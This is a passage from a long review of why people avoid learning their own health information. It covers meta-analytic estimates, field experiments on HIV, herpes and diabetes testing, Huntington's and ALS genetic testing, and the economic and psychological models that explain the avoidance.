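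These figures are less certain than the number of participants suggests. One American study of people who did not return for HIV test results contributed 366,280 participants, almost two-thirds of the total. Offer and colleagues used random-effects models, which assume that the true rate varies from study to study and so keep one huge study from dominating the estimate. The precision of an estimate then depends mostly on how many studies there are and how much their results differ. The estimate for cancer draws on 25 studies and has a fairly narrow interval.

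Three studies cover Alzheimer's disease, and the interval around their average, from 2% to 81%, is too wide to be informative. One surveyed 167 Belgian students about predictive testing. Another asked British patients with mild dementia, and their carers, about being told the diagnosis. The third covered 34 people in the United States who were at risk of a rare inherited form. These groups faced such different questions that the average does not represent any of them well.

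The participants also do not represent the world's population. Half of the studies come from the United States and very few from South America or Africa, and 82% of the studies did not sample people at random.

### What the 30% counts

The pooled rate combines what people did with what they said they would do. It includes emergency patients who refused a rapid HIV test, Brazilian women who missed the appointment for a Pap smear result, cancer survivors who stay away from doctors, and survey respondents who said they would rather not know something. *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary of the study, omits the words "or were likely to avoid" from its title.

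Some of this behavior may not have been information avoidance. One of the few diabetes studies followed 430 Malaysian women who had developed diabetes in pregnancy and were due for a glucose test after the birth. A woman with a newborn can miss that appointment because she is exhausted. Other studies could underestimate avoidance, because someone who tells an interviewer that she would want a result may refuse it when a doctor offers it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so the 30% is best read as a rough average of several different quantities.

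### Why 40% and 80% can both be right

The meta-analysis found a 40% avoidance rate for Huntington's disease, but more than 80% of UK adults at 50% risk had not taken the test by 2014. The figures differ largely because the researchers counted different groups of people.

The 40% figure comes from six studies with 1,082 participants in total. Three of them, from Canada, Germany and the United States, measured attitudes to predictive testing or intentions to use it. They were published between 1988 and 1993, so their participants were mostly considering testing before laboratories could offer the direct test. Huntington's families later showed that many people who say yes at that stage do not get tested.

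The other three studies came from testing programs. One described 12 years of testing at a German center, one reported on presymptomatic tests in Italy, and one compared participants in the Dutch program with nonparticipants. Research of this kind tends to miss people who never contact a clinic. For example, *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017), which was not part of the meta-analysis, reviewed two decades of predictive testing in Genoa. Its sample was the 299 people who had applied for testing, so any dropout rate calculated from it would leave out everyone at risk who never applied.

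A 40% refusal rate among people who come forward is compatible with about 80% of people at risk being untested. Suppose that 290 of every 1,000 people at risk (an invented number) contact a clinic, and that 40% of them withdraw before the result. The remaining 174 take the test, an uptake of 17.4%, which is the UK estimate. Neither the 40% nor the 80% measures deliberate avoidance among everyone at risk, because the 40% leaves out avoiders who never came forward and the 80% includes people who are not avoiding anything.

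### Collecting HIV results in Malawi

A more direct way to measure avoidance is to offer people a real result and see whether they take it. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) reports such an experiment. In the summer of 2004, nurses went door to door in about 120 villages in rural Malawi and offered free HIV tests. Of the 3,185 people they asked, 91% accepted. The test needed only a mouth swab, and nobody had to promise to hear the result.

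Each participant then drew a token from a bag to determine the value of a voucher, which ranged from nothing to $3 and averaged about a day's wage. Two to four months later, participants could get their results at small tents, which the researchers had placed at random spots an average of two kilometers from people's homes and kept open for about a week. Participants could cash their vouchers only after hearing their results.

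Of the people who drew a zero and got no voucher, 34% came for their result. A voucher of any value raised attendance by 43 percentage points, and even vouchers worth about a tenth of a day's wage had a large effect. Each additional dollar added only about 9 points. Distance mattered less than money. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometers from the tent were about 4 points less likely to come.

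The vouchers were assigned at random, so people who received one were on average no keener to know their status than those who did not. Everyone had already been tested for free, so neither the price of the test nor fear of the procedure can explain who came for their results. Thornton also recorded who came, rather than relying on what people said they wanted.

Thornton's findings suggest that people who don't collect a test result aren't always avoiding it. Without vouchers, 66% of people didn't collect their results. Thornton's figures imply that only about 21% of those with vouchers stayed away, although they came from the same villages and faced the same disease. Most of the 66% therefore seem to have been mildly curious but didn't think the answer was worth the walk. Thornton also notes that close to 100% of people stay to hear the result when clinics offer rapid tests.

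The voucher may also have given people an innocent reason to visit the tent, when neighbors might otherwise have taken the visit as a sign that they had been unfaithful or felt ill. Or it may have compensated them for their fear. Thornton raises both possibilities, but attendance counts don't show how much each one mattered. Still, a fear that ten or twenty cents can outweigh is weak, unlike the fear that keeps people from taking a Huntington's test for decades.

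A minority may still have been avoiding bad news. People with HIV were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to collect their results, though this difference is only marginally significant. In Balaka, the district with the highest infection rate, the gap was 11 points. Some of those who stayed away may have suspected they were infected, while others may have been too ill to walk to the tent. The 21% who stayed away despite a voucher cannot all have been avoiding their results, because in two of the three districts the tents opened during planting season.

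The result was also of limited use to many who tested positive, because drugs that slow HIV were often hard to get in poor countries at the time. About two months after the results came out, Thornton's team interviewed participants in two districts, gave them about 30 cents and offered to sell them cheap condoms. Sexually active people with HIV who had learned their result were three times as likely to buy some as those who had not, but they bought only two more on average. Learning that they did not have HIV made no difference to people's purchases.

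*Do gifts increase consent to home-based HIV testing?*, a study in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, also found that small rewards influenced people. A gift voucher for families raised consent to an HIV test at home by 25 percentage points, and consent remained higher the next year, when there was no gift. The voucher was not compensation for travel, since people were tested at home. But consenting to a test is weaker evidence of wanting to know the result than collecting it is. In Malawi, nine in ten people agreed to a swab, but only a third of those without a voucher came to get their result.

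### Paying to avoid a herpes result

In Malawi, getting the result took time and a walk, so it was easier to avoid it. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) instead made avoidance cost money. They recruited 194 people, mostly students at the Claremont Colleges in California, and gave them a text about the two strains of the herpes simplex virus. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2 usually causes genital herpes. Neither is curable, but drugs can shorten outbreaks and reduce the risk of infecting a partner. According to the text, at least 54% of people in their twenties carry the virus.

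The participants then made several choices. In the main one, they could earn $11 and have their blood tested, or earn $1 and have the sample thrown away. Blood would be drawn either way, so a dislike of needles was no reason to refuse the test. Ganguly told KPBS (2014) that the blood of anyone who refused would go down the sink in front of them. An outside laboratory would send results confidentially, the researchers would never see them, and anyone who tested positive would get free counseling from a doctor.

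Thirteen people (6.7%) gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 test, and 23 (11.9%) did so to avoid the HSV-2 test. When the extra $10 went to those who skipped the test, 23% gave it up to be tested for HSV-1 and 25% for HSV-2. For each test, at least twice as many people gave up the money to be tested as to avoid testing.

According to the abstract of *Fantasy and Dread*, participants were three times more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test than the HSV-1 test, but the ratio in the full sample is about 1.8. The figures differ apparently because the main analysis uses only the half of participants who made the herpes choices before a separate lottery task. Because so few participants refused testing, the full sample gives the more reliable estimate.

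Refusing the test also cost less than it sounds. Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) describes the avoiders as willing to lose blood and forgo $10, but according to the instructions, each participant had only about a 1 in 10 chance of a blood draw, and the choices counted only for those who had one. Participants were told to answer as if they would be selected, and a careful person would choose the same way at any odds. Still, it is easier to give up $10 that will probably never be offered than to hand back $10 in cash.

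The experiment rules out most practical reasons for refusing a test, including its price, the trip to a clinic and the needle, but it does not fully rule out worries about privacy. In a survey afterwards, ten of the people who had given up money to avoid a test said they did not want to know their status. Nine of them cited the stress or anxiety of a positive result, but five also worried that other people would find out, and three mentioned insurance companies.

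In the same survey, people's stated wishes matched their choices poorly. When asked whether they would like to know if they had either virus, 83% said yes, including 15 of the 25 people who had given up money to avoid at least one test. Those 15 may have misread the choices, or felt that a responsible person ought to want to know. Conversely, of the 33 people who said they would rather not know, 23 had chosen to be tested when the test came with an extra $10.

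Only ten people both said they would rather not know and gave up money to avoid a test, although the totals for each were similar, at 17% and 13%. A survey can therefore come close to the right rate of avoidance while misidentifying most of the avoiders. For Huntington's disease, even the rate was wrong, because far more people said they would take the test than took it.

### Diabetes testing in China

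Herpes is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and the Claremont participants were young. Li, Meng, Song and Zheng studied diabetes, a more serious condition, in *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, a field experiment in China. They asked participants how likely they thought they were to have diabetes, then offered them a test. According to the experiment's registration (Meng and Song 2018), the price depended on which of three groups participants were randomly assigned to, and one group got the test for free. Another part of the experiment offered tests for both diabetes and cancer so that the researchers could compare the two.

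Some people declined the diabetes test even when it was free and required no effort. Price and inconvenience can't explain their refusal, though someone who feels healthy might decline out of indifference.

As the test became more expensive, people dropped out whether they thought their risk was low or high. It makes sense for low-risk people to drop out, because the test will probably tell them what they already believe. High-risk people have more to gain, since they could start treatment earlier. If a price still puts them off, their wish to know may have been weak, perhaps because they dreaded the answer. Li and colleagues explain the pattern with models of anticipatory utility, the well-being or distress that people feel now because of what they expect later.

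Someone already convinced that she has diabetes, or that she doesn't, learns little from a test, so a standard economic model without dread would also predict that people at both extremes drop out first. This explanation is less plausible for someone who needs a diagnosis to get treatment, because the test is useful to her even if the result doesn't surprise her.

The researchers' simulations suggest that the standard view underestimates how much subsidies or compulsory testing can achieve. The vouchers in Malawi similarly suggest that if many people are close to indifferent, a small push in either direction changes what they do.

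### Whether a treatment makes people more willing to know

Offer and colleagues note that avoidance in the meta-analysis is lowest for diabetes, which patients can manage, and highest for the two incurable brain diseases, with cancer and HIV in between. They expect people's beliefs about whether a disease is curable to play a key role in avoidance.

The order is weak evidence for this. Even the 16-point gap between diabetes and Huntington's disease could be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, their confidence intervals imply a difference of about −2 to 35 points. Researchers also measured avoidance differently across diseases, which may explain some of the differences in the estimates. Much of the HIV research used the number of people who refused a test or did not return for a result, while half of the Huntington's studies used attitudes or intentions.

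The diseases differ in severity as well as treatability. The herpes experiment partly separates the two, because neither strain is curable and the same drugs help with both. Almost twice as many people paid to avoid the HSV-2 result as the HSV-1 result, and 93% considered HSV-2 the worse one to have. On average, they put their chance of having HSV-2 at only 10%, compared with 34% for HSV-1. The fear or shame attached to a disease can therefore affect avoidance even when the treatment is the same.

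In another experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff found no such difference when the diseases were imaginary. They asked 236 American adults when they would get tested for two invented diseases. The participants feared one much more than the other (6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4), but 15% would have avoided the test for the more frightening disease and 16% the test for the less frightening one. This may be another case where hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones.

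The Malawi study provides a little evidence on whether the prospect of treatment makes people more willing to be tested. About a third of the participants thought that a treatment for HIV would become available within five years, and they were no more likely than the others to accept a test. However, almost everyone accepted, which left little room for a difference, and a treatment that might arrive in five years is not the same as one available now.

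Breast cancer genes seem to offer a better comparison with Huntington's disease. A woman who carries a harmful variant of *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* can have extra screening or preventive surgery, so she can act on the result of a predictive test. The meta-analysis includes a study of BRCA testing in 804 members of high-risk Korean families, but its cancer category combines that study with surveys of the general public. The 29% figure for cancer is therefore a poor guide to how many women decline a BRCA test.

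The 41% avoidance figure for Alzheimer's disease is out of date as evidence of how treatability affects avoidance. It comes from three studies published between 1997 and 2013, before doctors could prescribe antibody drugs that slow the disease and before US regulators cleared the first blood test for it in 2025. That test is for people who already have symptoms. A patient with memory problems who refuses it is avoiding an explanation for symptoms she has noticed, which is a different decision from James Watson's refusal to learn his future risk.

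Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), called motor neuron disease in the UK, allows the closest comparison because one inherited form has a treatment and another does not. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and patients die on average within two to five years of their first symptoms. *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Howard, Chaouch and colleagues, 2024) attributes 10 to 15% of cases to a variant in a single gene. In families of European descent, variants in *SOD1* account for 10 to 15% of inherited cases and a variant in *C9orf72* for up to 40%. A carrier's child usually has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, as in Huntington's disease.

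Patients with *SOD1* variants can take tofersen, a drug that reduces production of the harmful protein. US regulators approved it under an accelerated procedure, and patients showed some improvement after six months. Similar drugs aimed at *C9orf72* have so far failed to help patients in trials. If treatability affects the decision to get tested, healthy people from *SOD1* families should be more willing to take a predictive test than those from *C9orf72* families.

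The comparison would still be imperfect. *C9orf72* can also cause frontotemporal dementia, which changes a person's behavior and personality, giving people another reason to fear the result. At least two-thirds of carriers in the general population never fall ill, so a positive result is less informative than one for Huntington's disease. Doctors prescribe tofersen to patients who already have ALS, and a trial is testing whether it can delay or prevent symptoms in healthy carriers. Until the results are in, the main medical benefits of knowing early are a place in such a trial and a quicker start to treatment.

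Howard, Bekker and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive genetic testing in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)*, expect the trial to affect how many people ask for a predictive test. They interviewed 14 people in the UK who had taken or considered one. Eight came from families with the *C9orf72* variant and only two from families with a *SOD1* variant, so the interviews cannot show which group is more willing to be tested. Much better evidence would be the number of tests taken for each gene, along with a sound estimate of how many relatives were eligible.

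The interviews suggest that a result can be useful even without a treatment. Martina, who tested positive, had been influenced by information about screening embryos for the family's variant. Prakash, untested and in his sixties, said that knowing about reproductive options 25 years earlier would have changed his decision about finding out. Megan volunteered for research after her positive result and said it helped her feel that she was doing something.

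## Economic models in which expectations affect well-being

Some students in the Claremont experiment gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes. Standard economic theory rules this out, because free information can never make a person worse off on average if she cares only about outcomes. To explain avoidance, economists therefore had to drop some of the assumptions behind that result.

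### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose the healthy 25-year-old whose father has Huntington's disease must plan either for a long career or for the disease, for instance by having children early and saving for care. The numbers below show, on an arbitrary scale, how well her life goes in each case.

| | She does not carry the gene | She carries the gene |
|---|---|---|
| She plans for a long career | 1 | −0.6 |
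| She plans for the disease | 0.4 | 0 |

Being free of the gene matters most to her, but the wrong plan lowers her payoff by 0.6 whether or not she has the gene. At 50% risk and without a test, both plans give her an expected payoff of 0.2 (half of 1 minus half of 0.6 for one, half of 0.4 for the other). With a test, she always picks the right plan and gets 1 if she is free of the gene and 0 if she has it, which averages 0.5. The test therefore has an instrumental value of 0.3, the gain from a better decision.

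The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Let p be her chance of carrying the gene and u the payoff from a plan. Then:

p × (best u if carrier) + (1 − p) × (best u if not) ≥ best single plan's [p × (u if carrier) + (1 − p) × (u if not)]

The left side is what she expects with the test, when she can choose a separate plan for each state. The right side is what she expects without it, when she must use one plan for both. A tested person could still choose that one plan in both states, so she cannot do worse. If the same plan is best in both states, the two sides are equal and the test neither helps nor hurts her. An unreliable test can't hurt her either, because she can ignore it.

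In this example, the instrumental value is 0.6p when the risk p is at most 50% and 0.6(1 − p) when it is higher. The value peaks at a risk of 50%, and most people with that risk of Huntington's disease decline the test.

The proof assumes that the test costs nothing, that nobody else, such as an insurer, reacts to the result, that the woman draws correct conclusions from it, and that she cares only about how her life turns out. The last assumption is the least realistic, because her expectations will also affect how she feels in the years before any symptoms appear.

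### Anxiety as part of well-being

In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed a formal theory of anticipatory utility, in which people get utility from their beliefs as well as from outcomes. In lecture slides, Leahy (2017) lists fear, suspense, hopefulness and anxiety among the feelings it covers.

Kőszegi (2003) applied the theory to patients in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*. The standard account does not easily explain several findings about cancer. In one study, 40% of high-risk patients declined a test for genes that cause breast and ovarian cancer, and in another, 57% declined to learn the result of a similar test for colon cancer, although the results were free and anonymous. A review of 12 studies found that 34% of women with symptoms of breast cancer waited three months or more before seeking help. Women whose symptoms were getting worse waited longer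 than the others, even though they had more to gain from seeing a doctor.

In Kőszegi's model, a patient's current well-being depends on the health she expects in the future, given what she knows. If each extra point of expected health adds less to her well-being than the one before (a concave function), bad news hurts her more than good news pleases her. She is then averse to information in the same way many people are averse to financial risk.

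If good health scores 100, illness scores 0, and well-being is the square root of the expected score, a woman with a 50% chance of good health has a well-being of √50, or about 7.1. A test would change her well-being to √100 = 10 or √0 = 0 with equal probability, an average of 5. If she could do nothing with the result, learning it would lower her well-being by about 2.1 on average.

Usually she can act on a diagnosis, so she faces a trade-off. Suppose going without one sometimes leads to the wrong treatment, which lowers her health by 10 points on average. Untested, she expects a score of 40, and her well-being is about 6.3. This is still more than the 5 she can expect if tested, so she avoids the doctor. If going without a diagnosis lowered her health by 30 points, her well-being would be only about 4.5, and she would want to know. The break-even point is a loss of 25 points, half of the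 health she could expect with the right treatment.

Kőszegi also shows that this kind of avoidance has limits. If doctors can fully cure every condition, no diagnosis is bad news, and the patient always wants to know. Anxiety about news cannot explain why people neglect sunscreen, since they don't have to learn anything before putting it on. Such anxiety also almost never keeps a patient from hearing *small* news that would help her. Suppose the two possible scores are 49 and 51 and ignorance lowers the score by 0.2 points, so both the gap and the reduction are one-fiftieth as large as in the first example. The benefit of better treatment falls roughly in proportion, from about 0.75 to 0.014. The loss from anxiety falls much further, from about 2.1 to 0.0004, because the square-root curve is almost straight over such a short range.

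A woman might therefore see a doctor promptly about breast inflammation, which is very unlikely to be cancer, but avoid seeing one about a lump. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, she would do the opposite.

The patient in Kőszegi's model may avoid information, but she knows her true odds and correctly interprets whatever she learns. This does not describe the untested people in the PHAROS study, who gave low estimates of their risk even when a neurologist saw clear signs of disease.

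### A model in which people can hold comforting beliefs

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) also drops the assumption that beliefs are accurate. In its model, people hold whatever beliefs give them the highest average well-being, weighing the pleasure of optimism against the bad decisions it leads to. A little optimism usually raises well-being because small departures from the best decision do little harm. Someone who saves slightly too little for retirement because she expects good investment returns loses almost nothing, and she enjoys her optimism the whole time. "Optimal" here means only that the beliefs maximize the person's own payoffs, including comfort.

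Oster and colleagues added a medical test to this model. Their version has three periods:

- At time 0, a person at risk decides whether to take the test, which has a real cost C in money and time.
- At time 1, she chooses a plan and feels good or bad about the future she expects.
- At time 2, she learns whether she carries the gene and lives with the consequences of her plan.

An untested person can hold any belief π about her chance of carrying the gene, whatever her true chance p is, but she must then act on π. If she gets tested, she has to believe the result.

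The payoffs are those in the table above, with letters in place of the two losses of 0.6. The Greek letter Ω (omega) stands for the loss when a carrier plans for a long career, and Φ (phi) for the loss when a non-carrier plans for the disease. Both are below 1, and the simplest case sets them equal. A weight δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much her feelings at time 1 count compared with the outcome at time 2. An untested person's total well-being is then:

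δ × (the payoff she expects, believing π) + (the payoff she will get on average, given p)

With equal losses, she plans for a long career whenever π is 0.5 or less. Every belief in that range leads to the same plan and outcomes, so she may as well hold the most pleasant one, π = 0. With that belief, she expects a payoff of 1, and her total is δ + (1 − p) − pΩ.

Her alternative is to plan for the disease. The most pleasant belief that leads her to that plan is a π just above 0.5, which gives her a total of 0.5δ(1 − Ω) + (1 − p)(1 − Ω). Setting the two totals equal gives the risk at which she switches:

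p* = 0.5 + δ(1 + Ω) ÷ 4Ω

Without anticipatory feelings (δ = 0), she switches at 50%, as in the standard theory. With δ = 0.5 and Ω = 0.6, she keeps believing she is healthy, and planning accordingly, until her true risk reaches 83%.

If she takes the test, she always plans correctly and expects what she will get, so her total is (1 + δ)(1 − p) − C. For any risk up to p*, subtracting the untested total leaves:

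Value of testing = p(Ω − δ) − C

If the result is good, nothing changes, because she already believed she was healthy and had planned for it. If it is bad, which happens with probability p, she gains Ω by correcting her plan but loses δ because she can no longer look forward to a healthy life. The table shows this calculation for p = 0.5 and Ω = Φ = 0.6.

| Weight on feelings (δ) | Untested: feelings + outcome | Tested: feelings + outcome | Value of testing before C |
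|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0.20 | 0 + 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 + 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 + 0.20 | 0.35 + 0.50 | −0.05 |

The first woman will take the test unless the cost is very high. The second will take it only if the cost is below 0.05, so a few appointments and a day off work might deter her. The third would refuse even a free test, and because δ exceeds Ω for her, she would refuse it at any level of risk.

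The formula also suggests that a treatment could lead more people to get tested. If a drug helped only carriers who knew their status early, not knowing would do a carrier more harm. Raising Ω from 0.6 to 0.8 would change the value of testing for the third woman from −0.05 to 0.05, and she too would take a cheap test.

### How the models fit what people do

Low uptake of testing is the easiest fact to explain. The standard theory can explain it only if testing has a high cost, in this example more than 0.3, or half of what a person loses by getting her whole life plan wrong. A few hundred dollars and some appointments hardly amount to that. Both kinds of anticipatory model can explain low uptake with a small cost or none.

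In a 2011 working paper, Oster and colleagues fitted the optimal expectations model to the PHAROS figures on testing and life choices, assuming that the test costs little. In the best fit, most people were either unwilling to test at any price or close to indifferent, and the loss from a wrong plan was about 180 times the cost of the test. Making the test free would raise the testing rate only from 5% to about 10%. The fit was only slightly worse when they set δ to zero, as in the standard model, and let the loss from a wrong plan differ between carriers and non-carriers. But the test then had to cost about six times what a carrier loses by planning wrongly, and a wrong plan had to be ten thousand times worse for a non-carrier than for a carrier. The case against the standard model therefore rests more on these implausible values than on how closely it fits the data.

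The second fact is that people took the test more often as their risk rose. If planning for the disease when healthy is as bad as planning for health when ill, the standard theory predicts that demand peaks at 50% risk and then falls. The peak moves to a higher risk if planning for the disease when healthy is the worse error. To explain why people at 90% risk still behaved as if they were healthy, it would have to be at least nine times as bad. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather have children too early or too late, and asked the same about retirement. People were split almost evenly, with 57% preferring to have children too late and 50% preferring to retire too late. The survey did not measure how strong these preferences were, and respondents were not chosen for being at risk of Huntington's disease.

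Information aversion alone does no better here. Oster and colleagues examine a simple version in which people are most comfortable with uncertainty when their risk is 50%. If losses are equal, the test in this version is exactly as attractive at 20% risk as at 80%.

The optimal expectations model only partly fits the rise in testing with risk. The value of testing grows with risk below p* for anyone whose δ is smaller than Ω, but shrinks above p*. For the woman with δ = 0.5, the value peaks at about 0.08, falls to 0.01 at 90% risk, and is negative beyond 91%. In PHAROS, however, testing was most common among people whom the examining neurologist considered at least 99% certain to have the disease. The model can explain their testing if they estimated their own risk to be much lower than the neurologist did. Otherwise, they must have had a reason to test that the basic model omits.

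The third fact, that people hold optimistic beliefs, counts against the standard theory and Kőszegi's, both of which assume that beliefs are always accurate. Optimal expectations predicts too much optimism. Under that model, an untested woman who plans for a long career should put her chance of carrying the gene at zero, but PHAROS participants with few signs put it at about 40% on average. Oster and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to 50% because it was their risk at birth, or that any answer below 50% may mean "I don't think I have it". The second suggestion doesn't explain the answers of people with the clearest signs, which averaged 52%.

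They also consider a model of wishful thinking by Guy Mayraz, in which desire shifts a person's beliefs by a fixed formula:

π = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)k]

A value of k above 1 makes her optimistic. Beliefs still rise with actual risk, as they did in PHAROS. But the value of k that lowers a 50% risk to a belief of 40% (k = 1.5) lowers a 99% risk only to 98.5%, far above the reported 52%. Neither model matches the reported beliefs unless people were also missing much of the evidence.

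Huntington's disease can make patients unaware of their own symptoms, which may lead them to be optimistic about their health and avoid testing. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a reply to Oster and colleagues, argues that the optimal expectations model ignores this cause, and that the omission matters for other illnesses. Conclusions drawn from Huntington's disease may not apply to HIV or cancer, where the brain is usually unaffected early on. But impaired awareness cannot be the whole explanation, since healthy people decline the test too.

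Oster and colleagues also published a correction in 2016. The curve of actual risk they had compared with people's beliefs was inaccurate, partly because of an error and partly because better data had since become available. The beliefs and their contrast with the neurologists' ratings were reported correctly. The finding that beliefs rose by only 1 point for every 10 points of actual risk is less secure, because it presumably relied on the same calculation of actual risk.

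The fourth fact is that people take the test to confirm symptoms they have already acknowledged. Oster and colleagues explain this by adding to the model a benefit from having proof of the disease, for example for a disability claim. Someone who already accepts that she is ill has no comforting belief to lose, so she will take the test if the proof is worth more than the cost. The woman with δ = 0.7 would refuse a free test for years and then ask for one once her symptoms were undeniable. The information-averse model explains this fact equally well, because undeniable symptoms also remove the uncertainty that its patients want to preserve.

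In the standard theory, a cost high enough to deter people from testing while they are uncertain would usually also deter those who only want proof, unless proof were worth more to them than avoiding the losses from planning wrongly, which seems unlikely. But testing among people who already have symptoms is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. A neurologist who sees a patient with involuntary movements may order the test as part of the diagnosis, and the patient then has to do little more than agree. Her test may reflect medical routine more than the value she places on proof.

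The optimal expectations model is best at explaining the direction of the four facts, although it needs an extra assumption for the fourth and gets the size of the optimism wrong. There is stronger evidence for the broader idea that people value what they can look forward to than for this particular model.

### Small costs and procrastination

Procrastination is a rival explanation that doesn't require dread. People put off many useful things because the effort comes today and the benefit later. Suppose that the effort of going to the clinic reduces a woman's well-being by 10 units, that each month without a result reduces it by 3 because she plans less well, and that she gives anything after this month half its weight. Going now means a loss of 10. Going next month means a loss of 13, which she counts as 6.5, so she decides to go next month. Next month she faces the same choice and puts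 it off again. She can remain untested for decades without ever deciding against the test, and may sincerely intend to take it.

Oster and colleagues take procrastination seriously as an explanation, since many people also neglect retirement savings that would clearly benefit them. But they argue that it explains only why a small cost has a large effect. In its simple form, it does not explain why people would underestimate their risk or plan as if they were healthy.

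They also doubt that the test's cost or the time it took was the main obstacle. Asked why they had not taken the test, only 20% of PHAROS participants called its financial cost a somewhat or extremely important reason, and only 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was important. Canadians, who have public health care and less reason to fear losing insurance, took the test only slightly more often than Americans (about 7% compared with 5%). The two countries differ in other ways, and a procrastinator may not see money or time as the reason for her delay. Still, neither finding suggests that a cheaper or quicker test would change much.

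The participants' behavior supports the same conclusion. People who keep returning to a research site for years can generally keep appointments. However, study staff presumably scheduled those visits, whereas participants had to request a predictive test themselves.

Procrastination is a more plausible explanation for the HIV results in Malawi, where a voucher worth a tenth of a day's wage brought many more people to the tents. The two explanations can also work together. For the woman whose test is worth 0.05, a little dread removes most of the benefit, and a minor inconvenience is then enough to stop her from taking it. An offer to book the appointment might change her mind, but not that of the woman for whom the test is worth −0.05.

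### Whether anyone can choose a belief

The most obvious objection to optimal expectations is that people cannot believe things at will. If a stranger offered the 25-year-old a large sum to believe sincerely that she did not carry the gene, she might want the money but be unable to form the belief. It also seems odd for people to work out the most comfortable belief from their true odds, because they would have to know those odds already.

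Oster and colleagues reply that people need not literally choose their beliefs. They may instead ignore signs that contradict what they hope. A woman who drops a cup, for example, can blame tiredness, avoid websites that list early symptoms, and never ask her brother whether he has noticed anything. None of these steps is a decision to believe that she is healthy, but together they can keep her estimate of her risk low.

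Experiments give this some support. Leahy cites work by Balcetis and Dunning in which a monetary reward influenced how people perceived something ambiguous, and work by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross in which people interpreted evidence in ways that justified their decisions. In both cases, the evidence could reasonably be read in more than one way. These findings make it plausible that a person at 50% risk can convince herself that her risk is 40%, but they do less to explain how someone with unmistakable symptoms could believe her risk is zero.

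The models also differ on whether the person still has access to her real odds. In Mayraz's version, she does not. In the optimal expectations model, as Oster and colleagues describe it, she is more like two selves, one of whom could still state the true risk if pressed. Paying people for accurate estimates might distinguish the two models, since only someone who still knew her real odds could improve her answer to earn the money. PHAROS asked people for their estimates but was not designed to test this.

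For testing, the most important assumption is that a result ends comforting beliefs. Oster and colleagues themselves cite evidence that seems to conflict with this. In a later paper, Thornton found that about 70% of people in her data who had been told they had HIV reported two years afterwards that there was little or no likelihood that they had it. Some may have been hiding their status from an interviewer. If the others meant what they said, they were discounting a result they had already received. People who can do that have less to fear from a test, so it is harder to explain avoidance as a way of protecting a belief that the test would destroy.

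A less exact result leaves more room for hope, so Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test could attract some people who refuse a perfect one. By contrast, Kőszegi concludes that, under certain assumptions about how people dread bad news, a patient who is willing to see any doctor prefers the one who can tell her the most, if the price is the same. The younger Dutch gene carriers who wanted only a rough prediction of when their symptoms would start fit the first view better.

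## Psychological models and the experiments that test them

The economic models explain that people avoid medical information because knowing it would make them less comfortable. They don't explain what people dread about a result, or why two people with the same odds choose differently. Psychologists have tried to answer both questions, mostly with surveys and with experiments in which they change one feature of the situation and count how many people still want to know.

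### Beliefs, obligations and feelings

In the 2010 review in which they defined information avoidance, Sweeny, Melnyk, Miller and James Shepperd gave three reasons for it. Information can force people to give up a belief they value, oblige them to do something they don't want to do, or make them feel bad. After a positive Huntington's test, the 25-year-old whose father has the disease would have to stop believing that she may well stay healthy. She might also feel obliged to tell her partner and rethink having children, and she would be frightened.

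According to the review, people should also be more inclined to avoid news when they cannot control the outcome, lack the resources to cope with it, expect the news to be bad, or find it hard to get or understand.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who expect bad news are more likely to avoid information. Hua (2022), in *Information Unwantedness and the Decision to Avoid Health Information*, offered people an estimate of their risk of a disease and asked how much they wanted to see it. The more likely they thought unwelcome news was, the less they wanted the estimate (a correlation of 0.42). But *Predictors of Information Avoidance* reports two studies of non-medical information, about a romantic relationship and about people's own attractiveness. Avoiders and seekers in these studies did not differ in what they expected to hear, so people can apparently dread a result without thinking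 it likely.

The three reasons make a rather loose theory, because almost any refusal fits at least one of them after the fact, and a serious diagnosis usually involves all of them. To show that one reason matters, researchers have to vary it while holding the others constant. They have done this most directly with unwanted action.

### When a result demands action

*Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* (2013), by Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd, begins with surveys in which people said they avoided medical information because it might oblige them to do something they didn't want to do. Nigerian women with a suspicious breast lump said they had avoided doctors mainly because they feared needing a mastectomy. Many immigrants in Belgium said they avoided HIV tests because they would have to report a positive result to the government, which could endanger their citizenship applications.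 Because people often misjudge their own motives, Howell and Shepperd also ran three experiments.

Howell and Shepperd had an experimenter in medical scrubs show students a video about "TAA deficiency", supposedly a disorder in how the body processes nutrients. They used an invented disease so that no student would have a family history of it or know anything about it. The students filled in an online risk calculator and chose whether to see their result. They believed that state law would require anyone at high risk to take a definitive test within two weeks. Howell and Shepperd varied how unpleasant that test, or the treatment after it, would be.

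| Milder and harsher demand | Participants | Declined, milder demand | Declined, harsher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek swab or cervical exam | 112 women | 45% | 66% |
| No treatment mentioned or pills for an unstated period | 82 women | 43% | 67% |
| Pills for two weeks or for life | 66 women and men | 21% | 52% |

The groups were similarly worried about the disease and thought it similarly serious, and neither factor predicted who declined. The demands themselves therefore seem to have put people off.

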